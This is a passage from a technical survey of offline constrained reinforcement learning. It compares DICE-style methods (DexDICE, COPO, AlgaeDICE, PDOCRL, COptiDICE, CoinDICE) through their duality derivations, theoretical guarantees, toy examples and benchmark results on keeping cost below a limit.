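
The solution has the same form as COptiDICE's. The logarithm of $d^P/d^D$ replaces the reward, where $d^D$ is the distribution of the unlabelled data, and a bonus $\lambda$ for pairs inside the safe support replaces the cost penalty. To decide which pairs are inside, DexDICE trains a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled data. It then sets a threshold that rejects just under a chosen share $\kappa$ of the safe records, with $\kappa$ set to 1% in the main experiments.

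An older approach penalises the KL divergence from $d^S$ as well as from $d^P$, which makes the policy copy how often the safe demonstrators take each action, and therefore their slowness. Suppose that in the three-action problem the fast demonstrators choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the safe ones choose B 20% of the time and C 80%. With equal weight on the two divergences, the policy chooses B a third of the time, for a reward of 0.27. The support constraint removes A and keeps the fast demonstrators' even split between B and C, for a reward of 0.4. This is half of what B alone would earn, because the projection doesn't take into account that B is better than C.

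Seo and colleagues compared the two kinds of constraint in an 11×11 grid world that they could solve exactly. As they made the safe demonstrations worse, return fell under the divergence penalty, but return stayed high and cost stayed low under the support constraint.

DexDICE has the same difficulty with overlap as COPO. If the fast demonstrators always choose A, every safe distribution has infinite KL divergence from theirs. Seo and colleagues therefore assume that some policy can stay within what both groups did. They note that total variation or the Wasserstein distance would remain finite without overlap, but that the result could not meaningfully imitate the fast demonstrations.

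The main test uses a relabelled benchmark of 38 simulated tasks, with 10 high-return and 10 low-cost trajectories taken from each and the whole dataset left unlabelled. The closest comparison is DemoDICE-S, which penalises divergence from the safe demonstrations. Return is normalised, and a normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe.

| Task family | DexDICE return | DexDICE cost | DexDICE safe tasks | DemoDICE-S return | DemoDICE-S cost | DemoDICE-S safe tasks |
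|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 17 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 18 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 7 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 5 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 9 |

DexDICE met the limit on 31 tasks, one fewer than DemoDICE-S, but its return was higher in every family. It had the highest return of any safe method on 19 tasks, counting ties, compared with nine for DemoDICE-S. The support constraint therefore improved return without making the policies safe on more tasks.

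The benchmark does not satisfy the assumption behind the zero-cost result. Its trajectories count as safe if their total cost is below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so safe demonstrations can contain costly actions. A support constraint cannot enforce such a budget. If the safe demonstrators chose A 5% of the time, A would be inside their support, and the exact solution could choose it 80% of the time, as the fast demonstrators do. The classifier's threshold gives some protection because it can reject actions that are much rarer among the safe demonstrations than in the unlabelled data.

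Seo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an ideal policy confined to the estimated support stays within the true support. Among other conditions, $\kappa$ must exceed $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of independent safe records. For $\kappa=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, that takes about 15,000 records, but ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps contain only 10,000. The theorem also does not cover the policy that is actually run, because weighted cloning produces a Gaussian, which gives some probability to every action, including those outside the estimated support. Replacing each proposed action with a nearby one inside that support reduces the mismatch, but some states may have no such action.

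DexDICE was also tested on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 joystick runs, including 10 that were fast and aggressive and 10 that were slow and careful. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming unsafely close to an obstacle, in 16.9 seconds on average. Cloning only the careful runs succeeded in eight trials and took 36 seconds. DemoDICE-U, a variant that uses the unlabelled data, also succeeded in eight, took 15.9 seconds and was too close to an obstacle 0.69% of the time. Ten trials without a failure are encouraging, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about 26% per trial.

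## Optimising the policy directly in a visitation-based problem

COptiDICE and DexDICE both produce a set of weights, and the agent runs an imperfect clone fitted to them. Optimising the policy directly avoids this cloning step. COPO does this by using a duality theorem to remove the visitation distribution from the problem. PDOCRL, the algorithm of Ko and colleagues, keeps a density ratio for estimating reward and cost, and adds the policy as a separate variable.

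### Removing the visitation distribution

The flow constraint in the linear programme has one equation per state and leaves the choice of actions open. For a fixed policy $\pi$ there is a stricter version, with one equation per state-action pair. In COPO's undiscounted setting it is

$$d(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a'),$$

together with the requirement that the entries of $d$ sum to one. If $\pi$ has a single long-run pattern of visits, the only solution is its own visitation distribution, $d^\pi$. As Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, point out, these equations determine $d$ whatever the objective is. The condition $d\ge0$ is therefore redundant.

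For a given $\pi$ and a given price $\lambda$, COPO's projection has to minimise $\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^R)+\lambda\big(\sum d\,C-b\big)$ over $d$, subject to these equations, where $\alpha$ scales the distance. Fenchel–Rockafellar duality replaces this constrained problem with an unconstrained one. It uses the conjugate of a convex function $F$,

$$F^*(y)=\max_x\,\big[\langle x,y\rangle-F(x)\big],$$

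where $\langle x,y\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For convex $F$ and $G$ and a matrix $A$, the theorem states that, under mild conditions,

$$\min_x\;F(x)+G(Ax)\;=\;\max_y\;-F^*(-A^\top y)-G^*(y).$$

The proof replaces $G(Ax)$ with $\max_y[\langle y,Ax\rangle-G^*(y)]$ and swaps the minimum and the maximum. The theorem is useful when $G$ enforces a hard constraint $Ax=c$, which means $G$ is zero where the constraint holds and infinite elsewhere. The conjugate of such a $G$ is $\langle c,y\rangle$, so the constraint becomes a linear term.

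In COPO, $x$ is the table $d$, and $A$ subtracts from each entry the inflow that $\pi$ sends to that pair. The difference must be zero, so $c=0$ and $G^*$ vanishes. $F$ contains the distance, the cost term and a multiplier $\rho$ for the sum of the entries. The new unknown $y$ has one number per state-action pair, $Q(s,a)$. The result of Polosky and colleagues, in the present notation, is

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\lambda\ge0,\;\rho,\;Q}\;-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^R}\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)-\lambda C(s,a)-\rho}{\alpha}\right)\right]-\lambda b-\rho,$$

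where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ an action from $\pi$ in that state. (The COPO paper prints the duality identity without the minus sign in front of $A^\top y$, but its final objective has the correct signs.) In the discounted version, $\gamma$ multiplies $Q(s',a')$, a term $-(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,a_0)]$ joins the objective, and $\rho$ is unnecessary because the flow constraint already fixes the total.

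$Q$ is a cost critic. It measures how good an action is when the only rewards are $-\lambda C$ and a penalty for departing from $d^R$, so the policy improves by shifting probability towards actions with higher $Q$. In the three-action problem with $d^R=(0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1)$, a KL divergence and $\alpha=1$, the solution has $\lambda=\log 4\approx1.39$ and the policy $(0.5,\,0.25,\,0.25)$. This is the same projection as before, but now the optimisation produces the policy directly. At this solution $Q$ is equal for all three actions, so no small change in the policy would help.

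For the Wasserstein distance, the objective is linear in $d$, and the penalty $f^*$ gives way to a restriction on the critic. With $\alpha=1$, the learner maximises $-\mathbb{E}_{d^R}[g]-\lambda b-\rho$, where

$$g(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)-\lambda C(s,a)-\rho$$

must not differ between two state-action pairs by more than the ground distance between them. A neural network can meet such a condition only approximately. The version with an entropy term also contains a sum of exponentials over every state-action pair. In a continuous problem that sum becomes an integral, which an average over samples from $d^R$ does not estimate directly.

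### Where the idea came from

Nachum, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *AlgaeDICE*, derived the first objective of this kind, for a problem with no cost limit. They maximise $J_R(\pi)-\alpha D_f(d^\pi\,\|\,d^D)$, and their objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[Q(s_0,\pi)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',\pi)]-Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\right],$$

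where $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi$. They found it by a change of variables, which Nachum and Dai later identified as an application of Fenchel–Rockafellar duality. COPO replaces $d^D$ with $d^R$ and the reward with $-\lambda C$, and adds the search for $\lambda$.

An ordinary offline actor-critic method weights states by how often they occur in the data when it improves the policy. Nachum and colleagues' main result is a proof that, if $Q$ is the exact minimiser, the gradient of their objective with respect to the policy equals the gradient that fresh trajectories from $\pi$ would give for the reward $R-\alpha f'(w)$. $Q$ implicitly corrects for which states $\pi$ visits. With $f(x)=\tfrac12x^2$, the second term becomes the critic's squared error, so the actor and the critic share a single objective.

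They tested this on a grid of four rooms, with 500 ten-step trajectories from a random policy, and solved for the critic exactly. AlgaeDICE did almost as well with this fixed dataset as with fresh data, while the actor-critic baseline did worse. On continuous robot tasks, where the agent could collect new data, AlgaeDICE was roughly competitive with the leading methods of the time, but the implementation departed from the theory by letting only 5% of the next-state value contribute to the critic's gradient, to stabilise training. With $\gamma=0.99$, the weights at a fixed point of such an update add up to about 0.01 instead of 1. The critic is then close to an ordinary one and loses most of the correction for visited states.

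### The price of removing it

Nachum and Dai describe a trade-off between two starting points. The flow constraint with one equation per state leads to a single minimisation, as in COptiDICE, but the solution is a value function, and obtaining the policy takes a further step. The equations for a fixed policy give the policy directly, as Polosky and colleagues also stress in their slides, but they lead to a min-max problem, for which stochastic gradient methods are harder to justify. The policy and the critic optimise the objective in opposite directions and can oscillate, and the objective need not be convex in $\pi$, as the junction example showed for cost.

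In COPO's version, the maximum over $\lambda$ is infinite for any fixed policy whose cost exceeds the limit, because raising $\lambda$ always increases the objective. A learner therefore cannot finish the inner maximisation before it updates the policy, so it has to update all the unknowns together or cap $\lambda$.

The single-record bias of COptiDICE also occurs here, because $f^*$ is applied to an average over next states and each record has only one. Nachum and colleagues remove this bias by writing $f^*(y)$ as $\max_\zeta[y\zeta-f(\zeta)]$ and learning $\zeta(s,a)$ as a third function, so that the noisy term enters linearly. The optimal $\zeta$ is the density ratio $w$, so unbiased training reintroduces the quantity that duality had removed, though extracting the policy still does not depend on it.

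Finally, COPO takes its averages under $d^R$. If the data come from other policies, the learner must weight each record by an estimate of $d^R/d^D$. These weights can discard the most useful data. If the reward-optimal policy in the two-road problem always takes the costly road, every record of the free road gets zero weight. Those records make up 90% of the data and are the only evidence about the safe alternative.

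### Keeping the density ratio and adding the policy

The visitation distribution does two jobs in the linear programme. It gives the expected reward and cost, which only requires the ratio $w=d/d^D$ and averages over records. It also determines the policy, and division needs $d^D$ itself, or at least the data policy. Ko and colleagues, in the May 2026 version of their paper, separate the two jobs by adding a copy $\tilde d$ of the table:

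$$\max_{d,\tilde d\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)C(s,a)\le b,\qquad d=\tilde d,$$

$$\sum_a\tilde d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\quad\text{for every }s.$$

The copy appears on the left of the flow constraint and the original on the right. This makes a substitution possible. Given any $d$ and any policy $\pi$, set

$$\tilde d(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\Big].$$

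This $\tilde d$ satisfies the flow equation automatically, and dividing its entries by the total for each state returns $\pi$. The unknowns are now $d$ and $\pi$, and the only constraints left are $d=\tilde d$ and the cost limit. With a multiplier $Q(s,a)$ for each entry of $d=\tilde d$, and with $d=w\,d^D$, the Lagrangian becomes

$$L(w,\pi;Q,\lambda)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[Q(s_0,\pi)]+\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w\,(R-\lambda C+\gamma Q(s',\pi)-Q)\big]+\lambda b,$$

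where $w$, $R$, $C$ and $Q$ without arguments are at the recorded pair $(s,a)$. No data probabilities appear outside the averages. The next state enters linearly, so single records cause no bias. The same function results from AlgaeDICE's version with $\zeta$ if the penalty weight is zero and $R-\lambda C$ replaces $R$, so the two routes meet here.

PDOCRL looks for a saddle point of this function as a game among four players. In each round:

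- The density ratio $w$ takes a gradient step upwards, which adds weight to records where $R-\lambda C+\gamma Q(s',\pi)-Q$ is positive. A projection then returns it to the set of permitted ratios.
- The policy $\pi$ multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its $Q$-value and normalises.
- The critic $Q$ becomes the function in its class that gives the lowest estimate of $L$. It is high where the weights claim more visits than $\pi$ would generate, and low where they claim too few.
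- The multiplier $\lambda$ becomes zero if the reweighted cost $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[wC]$ is within the limit, and otherwise its cap, $1+1/\xi$, where $\xi$ is the slack.

The algorithm returns one of the policies at random, so the guarantee on cost is an average over that draw.

The two-road problem shows how the critic enforces flow. Suppose $\pi$ always takes the costly road, but the weights equal the policy correction, which is 1 on both roads. The weights then give the costly road a visitation of 0.09, while the inflow is 0.171. The critic pushes $Q$ down on the costly road and up on the free road. With $\lambda=0$ and no reward, a record from either road contributes $(\gamma-1)Q=-0.1\,Q$ to the step in $w$. The weights therefore rise on the costly road and fall on the free road, towards their correct values of 10 and 0.

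PDOCRL updates the multiplier using the cost of the weights, not a separate evaluation of the current policy. So, unlike PDCA, it does not need data that cover every intermediate policy.

### How cloning can fail with a good ratio

Ko and colleagues motivate the extra variable with an example where weighted cloning fails although the ratio is good. Each episode has one decision. Half the episodes start in state $c$, where neither action earns anything, and half in state $r$, where action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns nothing. The data contain all four state-action pairs equally often. The learner may choose between only two policies:

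| Policy | Action 1 in $c$ | Action 1 in $r$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/14 |

The learned ratio correctly puts all its weight on action 1 in $r$. In $c$, where the choice is irrelevant, it puts almost all its weight on action 0. With $n$ records, action 0 gets $2-1/n$ and action 1 gets $1/n$. Division turns this ratio into an optimal policy. Cloning with unlimited data also selects the good policy, by a margin of $\log 7/(2n)$.

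With $n$ actual records, cloning has to trade off fit between the two states. Each record of action 0 in $c$ favours the bad policy about as much as each record of action 1 in $r$ favours the good one, so cloning selects the policy with more records in its favour. The two kinds of record are equally likely to be the more numerous. Cloning selects the bad policy with probability at least 1/4 for every $n$, and this probability approaches 1/2 as $n$ grows.

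The construction is extreme. The learned ratio is the exact density ratio of an optimal policy, but that policy is not one of the two candidates, and the margin shrinks as the dataset grows. If the learner could fit each state separately, a single record of action 1 in $r$ would be enough to learn the right action there. But a neural network also has to share its capacity among states, and cloning gives it no information about which mistakes matter, whereas a critic does. In this example an accurate $Q$ is the same for both actions in $c$, so PDOCRL's policy update would depend only on $r$.

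### Spurious saddle points

Making the policy an unknown does not guarantee that the solution is optimal. In a large problem, $w$, $\pi$ and $Q$ come from restricted classes of functions, and a restricted critic may fail to detect a bad policy. Ko and colleagues prove this with a small deterministic problem with $\gamma=1/2$:

- From the start, going left leads to a state that pays 1 per step for ever.
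- Going right leads to a second choice. Left there leads to a state that pays 2 per step for ever, and right leads to a state that pays nothing.

Both first moves have the same value if the agent acts optimally afterwards, because the larger reward arrives one step later. The optimal candidate policy goes left immediately, while the bad one goes right twice and earns no reward.

Suppose the only available visitation distribution is that of the optimal policy, and the critic must be a multiple of the optimal value function. The optimal solution is then representable. But the critic's value for going right at the start is the same as for going left, because it is based on a good second choice. The weights are zero at the second choice, so the bad policy's mistake there has no effect on $L$. The bad policy, with the optimal weights and critic, is therefore a saddle point.

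In the original example every policy meets the constraint, so the failure only lowers reward, but the same failure can also hide a constraint violation. If the state that gives no reward also has a cost of 1 per step, and the limit is 0.1, the false saddle point remains. The weights are zero in that state, so the estimated cost is zero and $\lambda$ stays at zero, even though the bad policy's true cost is 0.25.

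The remedy is a larger class of critics, and two identities show what it must contain. $L$ equals $J_R(\pi)-\lambda(J_C(\pi)-b)$ for every $Q$ if $w$ is the true density ratio of $\pi$, and for every $w$ if $Q$ is the true value of $\pi$ for the reward $R-\lambda C$.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy at a saddle point and $\pi^*$ an optimal policy whose density ratio is available. By the saddle-point property and the first identity, $J_R(\pi^*)$ is at most the value of $L$ at $\hat\pi$ for any available choice of $Q$ and $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda=0$ and the true reward values of $\hat\pi$ gives $J_R(\hat\pi)\ge J_R(\pi^*)$. Choosing the cap $B=1+1/\xi$ and the matching values gives

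$$J_R(\pi^*)\le J_R(\hat\pi)-B\,\big(J_C(\hat\pi)-b\big).$$

If $\hat\pi$ exceeded the limit by $x$, its return would have to be at least $Bx$ higher than that of $\pi^*$. But the optimal multiplier is at most $1/\xi$, so exceeding the limit by $x$ can raise the return by at most $x/\xi$, which is less than $Bx$. Therefore $\hat\pi$ meets the limit and is optimal.

The argument uses the true value functions of $\hat\pi$, both for reward alone and for reward with cost penalised at weight $B$. Since $\hat\pi$ isn't known in advance, Ko and colleagues require the class to contain these functions for every candidate policy. The false saddle point above exists because the class lacks the bad policy's value functions.

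### What the guarantee requires

With $n$ independent records and enough rounds, the theorem for PDOCRL states that the returned policy's reward is within $\epsilon_n$ of the optimum and its cost is at most $b+\epsilon_n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For one cost limit, $\epsilon_n$ is of order

$$C^*\Big(\frac1\xi+\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C^*$ is the largest value that a permitted density ratio can take and $N$ is the product of the numbers of candidate ratios, policies and critics. At $\gamma=0.99$, the slack matters little unless it is near or below 0.01. As with POCC, the theorem permits a small violation.

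The learner must be given $C^*$ and the slack, and the permitted ratios must include that of an optimal policy. The data need to cover only that policy, but the critic class must contain the values of every candidate policy, including those the data provide no evidence about. PDOCRL thus replaces a demanding condition on the data with one on the critic class, though the class only has to contain these value functions, and the algorithm does not have to identify them all accurately.

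Ko and colleagues compare their assumptions with those of earlier methods. In the table, "standard routines" means a method makes a moderate number of calls to basic optimisers for its function classes, without having to solve a general min-max problem.

| Method | Partial coverage is enough | Standard routines | Needs $d^D$ or a reference policy | Functions that must be available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
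| Le and colleagues' method | No | Yes | No | Every regression target |
| PDCA | No | No | No | Values and density ratios of all policies |
| WSAC | Yes | No | Yes | Values of all policies, density ratio of the reference |
| POCC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optimal density ratio, sign functions for all candidate ratios |
| PDOCRL | Yes | Yes | No | Optimal density ratio, values of all policies |

PDOCRL is the only method in the table with the desired answer in each of the first three columns, but its advantage over POCC is narrower than that suggests. Ko and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a version that has no policy variable and recovers the policy by division, provided $d^D$ is known. The policy variable matters because $d^D$ is usually unknown. The basic optimisers are also an idealisation for neural networks, where no routine reliably finds the best function in the class.

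### The test without the policy variable

The practical version of PDOCRL trains networks for $w$, $\pi$ and $Q$ by simultaneous gradient steps. It clips the density ratio to at most 10 and returns the last policy instead of one picked at random. The theorem does not cover these changes.

It also replaces the average of $Q$ over start states with an average over all recorded states. The flow constraint then describes an agent that starts each run in a random recorded state. This can understate cost in the same way as the constraint in BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. In the two-road problem, always taking the costly road appears to cost 0.18 instead of 0.9.

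To test the effect of the policy variable, Ko and colleagues compared PDOCRL with a variant that learns a density ratio from the ordinary Lagrangian and then extracts a policy. They used eight simulated robot tasks, with three cost limits and three random seeds for each. Reward and cost are normalised, so a cost above 1 is unsafe.

| Task | PDOCRL reward | PDOCRL cost | Reward with extraction | Cost with extraction |
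|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.48 | 0.86 | −1.06 | 2.69 |
| CarRun | 0.80 | 0.11 | −0.59 | 4.63 |
| DroneRun | 0.10 | 0.84 | −0.26 | 0.35 |
| AntRun | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| BallCircle | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 2.19 |
| CarCircle | 0.63 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 3.87 |
| DroneCircle | −0.26 | 0.26 | −0.11 | 1.30 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.22 | 1.96 |

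PDOCRL's average cost was within the limit on all eight tasks, compared with three for the variant. The improvement in reward comes mainly from the ball and car tasks. On the two ant tasks, PDOCRL earned almost no reward, while the variant also stayed within the cost limit and earned slightly more. Individual runs varied widely. On DroneRun, PDOCRL's cost averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 1.01, so some runs must have exceeded the limit.

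Extraction probably does not fully explain the variant's poor results. COptiDICE also extracts its policy, by weighted cloning, and averages a reward of 0.55 on these tasks in the same paper, though at an unsafe cost. Unlike COptiDICE, the variant has no penalty to keep its density ratio near the data or to make the best ratio unique, so some of the difference may come from bad weights rather than from the step that turns them into a policy. Comparing both versions with the same learned ratio would separate the two causes.

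## Guarding against underestimated cost

Errors in estimated reward are often harmless. Lee and colleagues note that a learner can improve a policy as long as it ranks the actions correctly, even if their estimated values are wrong. Errors in estimated cost matter more, because the learner compares the estimated value with the cost limit. In the three-action problem, halving every estimated reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but halving every estimated cost makes always choosing A appear safe.

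Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours policies whose cost happens to be underestimated. Suppose 20 candidate policies each have a true cost of 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, and the cost estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each policy has a 16% chance of appearing safe, but there is a 97% chance that at least one will.

Agents that can still collect data can also underestimate cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute constraint violations partly to biased estimates of cumulative cost. They address this in part with truncated quantile critics, which estimate the distribution of future cost instead of only its mean. Some methods tolerate a poor cost estimate fairly well. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training their cost critic after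 as little as 20% of the usual steps, violations increased only slightly. However, an undertrained critic does not necessarily underestimate cost, so this result is weak evidence that their method tolerates underestimation, the more dangerous error.

### The worst reweighting of the data

The basic version of COptiDICE limits the reweighted cost $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[wC]$, and the full version limits an upper bound on it. The bootstrap, a standard way to get such a bound, resamples the records many times, estimates the cost from each new dataset, and takes a high percentile of the estimates. But every resampled dataset needs its own evaluation, which takes a lot of computation inside a training loop. COptiDICE instead searches for the reweighting of the records that gives the highest cost estimate for the policy.

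Let $x=(s_0,s,a,s')$ be a record together with a sampled start state, and let $\tilde p$ be a new distribution over the records. With the density ratio $w$ held fixed, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[w(s,a)\,C(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D)\le\epsilon,$$

$$\sum_a\tilde p(s,a)w(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\tilde p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\tilde p(s',a')w(s',a')\,\tilde p(s\mid s',a')\quad\text{for every }s.$$

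The first constraint keeps the new distribution $\tilde p$ close to the data. The second is the flow constraint, with start states and transitions also drawn from $\tilde p$. When $\epsilon=0$, $\tilde p$ must equal $d^D$, which gives the ordinary estimate if $w$ satisfies the flow constraint on the data.

The reduction to a single minimisation follows the same steps as the derivation of COptiDICE's main objective. With a multiplier $\chi(s)$ for each flow equation, the terms that multiply $\tilde p(x)$ add up to

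$$u_\chi(x)=w(s,a)\big[C(s,a)+\gamma\chi(s')-\chi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\chi(s_0).$$

With a multiplier $\tau\ge0$ for the KL limit, the inner problem is to maximise $\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[u_\chi]-\tau\,(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D)-\epsilon)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tilde p(x)\propto d^D(x)\,e^{u_\chi(x)/\tau}$, so records that make the policy look costly gain weight. Substituting this back leaves

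$$\min_{\tau\ge0,\;\chi}\;\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[e^{u_\chi(x)/\tau}\big]+\tau\epsilon.$$

An example without the flow constraint ($\chi=0$) shows the size of the effect. If $wC$ is 1 on 10% of the records and 0 on the rest, the ordinary estimate is 0.10. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the worst-case reweighting multiplies the weight of each costly record by 1.45 and the others by 0.95, which raises the estimate to about 0.145. For small $\epsilon$, the increase is roughly $\sqrt{2\epsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(u_\chi)}$, which is 0.042 here.

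The flow constraint makes the bound tighter. In the two-road problem, the policy that always takes the costly road has a ratio of 10 there and a cost of 0.9. Without the flow constraint, $\epsilon=0.01$ would raise the estimate to 1.33, although no policy's cost can exceed 1. With the constraint, every permitted reweighting gives exactly 0.9, because the start state and the transitions fully determine where the policy leads. In general, the average of $u_\chi$ is the doubly robust estimate described earlier, with $\chi$ standing in for future cost. A good $\chi$ cancels much of the variation between records, so the margin can be smaller.

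The bound is only meaningful if $w$ is close to a valid density ratio. Suppose the learner uses the policy correction for the same policy as $w$, which is 1 on both roads. The only reweighting that satisfies the flow constraint then moves nearly all the weight from the free road to the costly one. It gives the correct cost of 0.9, but its KL divergence from the data is 2.07. If $\epsilon$ is below 2.07, no reweighting qualifies. The minimisation over $\chi$ can then push the supposed upper bound below any number, and $\lambda$ would fall to zero. COptiDICE's exact solution avoids this because it satisfies the flow constraint on the data, but its intermediate weights may not.

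In each training step, COptiDICE updates $\nu$, then $\tau$ and $\chi$, and then adjusts $\lambda$ according to the difference between the bound and $b$. Lee and colleagues compute the bound on batches of about 1,024 records and acknowledge that this biases the result, because the logarithm is outside the average. The bias is in the unsafe direction, because the average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average, so for given $\tau$ and $\chi$ the batches understate the bound.

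### CoinDICE and its coverage guarantee

COptiDICE's bound simplifies a confidence interval from *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). CoinDICE takes a fixed policy $\pi$ and finds the lowest and highest values that the policy's reward or cost could have under slightly reweighted data. It solves for the density ratio again for each reweighting, using the stricter flow constraint with one equation per state-action pair. It therefore maximises over both $\tilde p$ and $w$ to get an upper bound on cost.

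As the number of records $n$ grows, the interval contains the true value with the intended probability. With the ordinary KL divergence, the algorithm sets $\epsilon$ to half a quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, divided by $n$. For a 95% interval this is $1.92/n$, so the $\epsilon$ of 0.01 in the example corresponds to 192 records. (The COptiDICE paper's remark on CoinDICE gives the whole quantile, $3.84/n$, which would make the margin about 41% wider.)

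The guarantee assumes that the records are independent, the density ratio is bounded, the solution is unique, and the set of functions used to check flow is rich enough. Records from one trajectory are not independent, though Dai and colleagues say their results may extend to long trajectories in which the influence of the starting state fades quickly.

Dai and colleagues tested CoinDICE's intervals on 200 random datasets per setting. On FrozenLake, the data policy had a value of 0.24 and the target policy 0.74, so the data differed greatly from what the target policy would produce. CoinDICE's intervals were narrower than those based on importance sampling, and their coverage was closer to the intended level. Coverage was worse on Reacher, a robot-arm task that needs neural networks, and Dai and colleagues suspect that the optimisation did not fully converge. For that task, they took the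 median estimate of a large ensemble of networks as the true value, so the test leaves out any error that the networks share.

COptiDICE fixes $w$, so it does not need to run CoinDICE's extra maximisation inside the policy search. Fixing $w$ also removes the coverage guarantee, and the resulting bound does not account for possible error in $w$.

COptiDICE also does not hold the policy fixed. Its flow constraint has only one equation per state, so reweighting can change the action proportions. Suppose the data for the three-action problem contain A, B and C with frequencies 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the policy chooses A and B equally often. The policy's cost is 0.5, and CoinDICE gives 0.5 for every $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, COptiDICE gives about 0.58, because the reweighted data contain more of A. In this case the simplification makes the bound too cautious, but errors in $w$ can make the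 bound too low.

Using CoinDICE inside the policy search would not fully solve the selection problem either, because its guarantee is for a policy chosen independently of the data. The upper end of a 95% interval is too low about 2.5% of the time, but with 20 independent candidates, at least one will be too low about 40% of the time. A designer can avoid this by holding some trajectories out of training and using them to bound the cost of the one policy that will be deployed. This bound also accounts for cloning errors, which COptiDICE's bound leaves out.

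### COPO's bound on distance plus cost

Polosky and colleagues adapt CoinDICE to COPO and present the result as a confidence bound on the true cost of the policy. The quantity they bound is in fact the whole projection objective,

$$\alpha D(d^\pi,d^R)+\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big),$$

where $D$ is the Wasserstein distance to the reward-optimal distribution. If $U$ is a valid upper bound on this sum and $\lambda>0$, then

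$$J_C(\pi)\le b+\frac{U-\alpha D(d^\pi,d^R)}{\lambda}\le b+\frac{U}{\lambda}.$$

A bound on cost follows, but it can be very loose because the second step discards the distance. For example, in the three-action problem with $d^R=(0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1)$, $\alpha=1$, B one unit from A and C farther from A, the projection moves 0.3 of the probability from A to B. The distance is then 0.3, the cost is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1. Even with perfect data, $U=0.3$ and the implied bound on cost is 0.8. The cost of $d^R$ before the projection was also 0.8, so the bound gives no evidence that the projection made the policy safer.

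Whenever the projection has to move the distribution to reach the limit, $U$ is at least $\alpha D$, so $b+U/\lambda$ is above $b$. To certify that the cost is within the limit, one would have to subtract a reliable lower bound on the distance or apply CoinDICE to the cost alone. The version with an entropy term, which Polosky's slides give for the experiments, is even worse, because that term can be negative and the sum can therefore be below zero while the cost exceeds the limit.

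The printed formula also appears to contain an error. It minimises over both the density ratio and the multipliers for the flow constraint, so a ratio that violates this constraint can make the result far too low. CoinDICE's upper bound maximises over the ratio, which prevents this.

The finite-sample statement has the same form as one in the CoinDICE paper. It assumes compact state and action spaces, a bounded density ratio from a class of smooth functions, and bounded, smooth features for checking flow. Let $r$ be the permitted divergence times $n$, and let $v$ be the sum of the VC dimensions (a measure of complexity) of the three function classes involved. With probability at least

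$$1-6\exp\!\Big(c_1+2(v-1)\log n-\frac{r}{18}\Big),$$

the bounded quantity is at most $U$ plus a correction. The correction includes $11Mr/(6n)$, where $M$ is at least the largest density ratio times the largest cost, and $c_1$ grows with the complexity of the classes.

These constants make the guarantee very weak at ordinary sample sizes. Even if each class has a VC dimension of 1 and an unspecified constant in $c_1$ is zero, 95% confidence with 10,000 records requires $r\approx785$, about 200 times the asymptotic value. The correction is then at least $0.14M$. With costs up to 1, that is at least seven times the earlier limit of 0.02. Dai and colleagues call their finite-sample bound conservative and use the asymptotic version in their experiments. The COPO paper reports no computed bounds for its policies and no test of coverage.

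### When the data are unsafe

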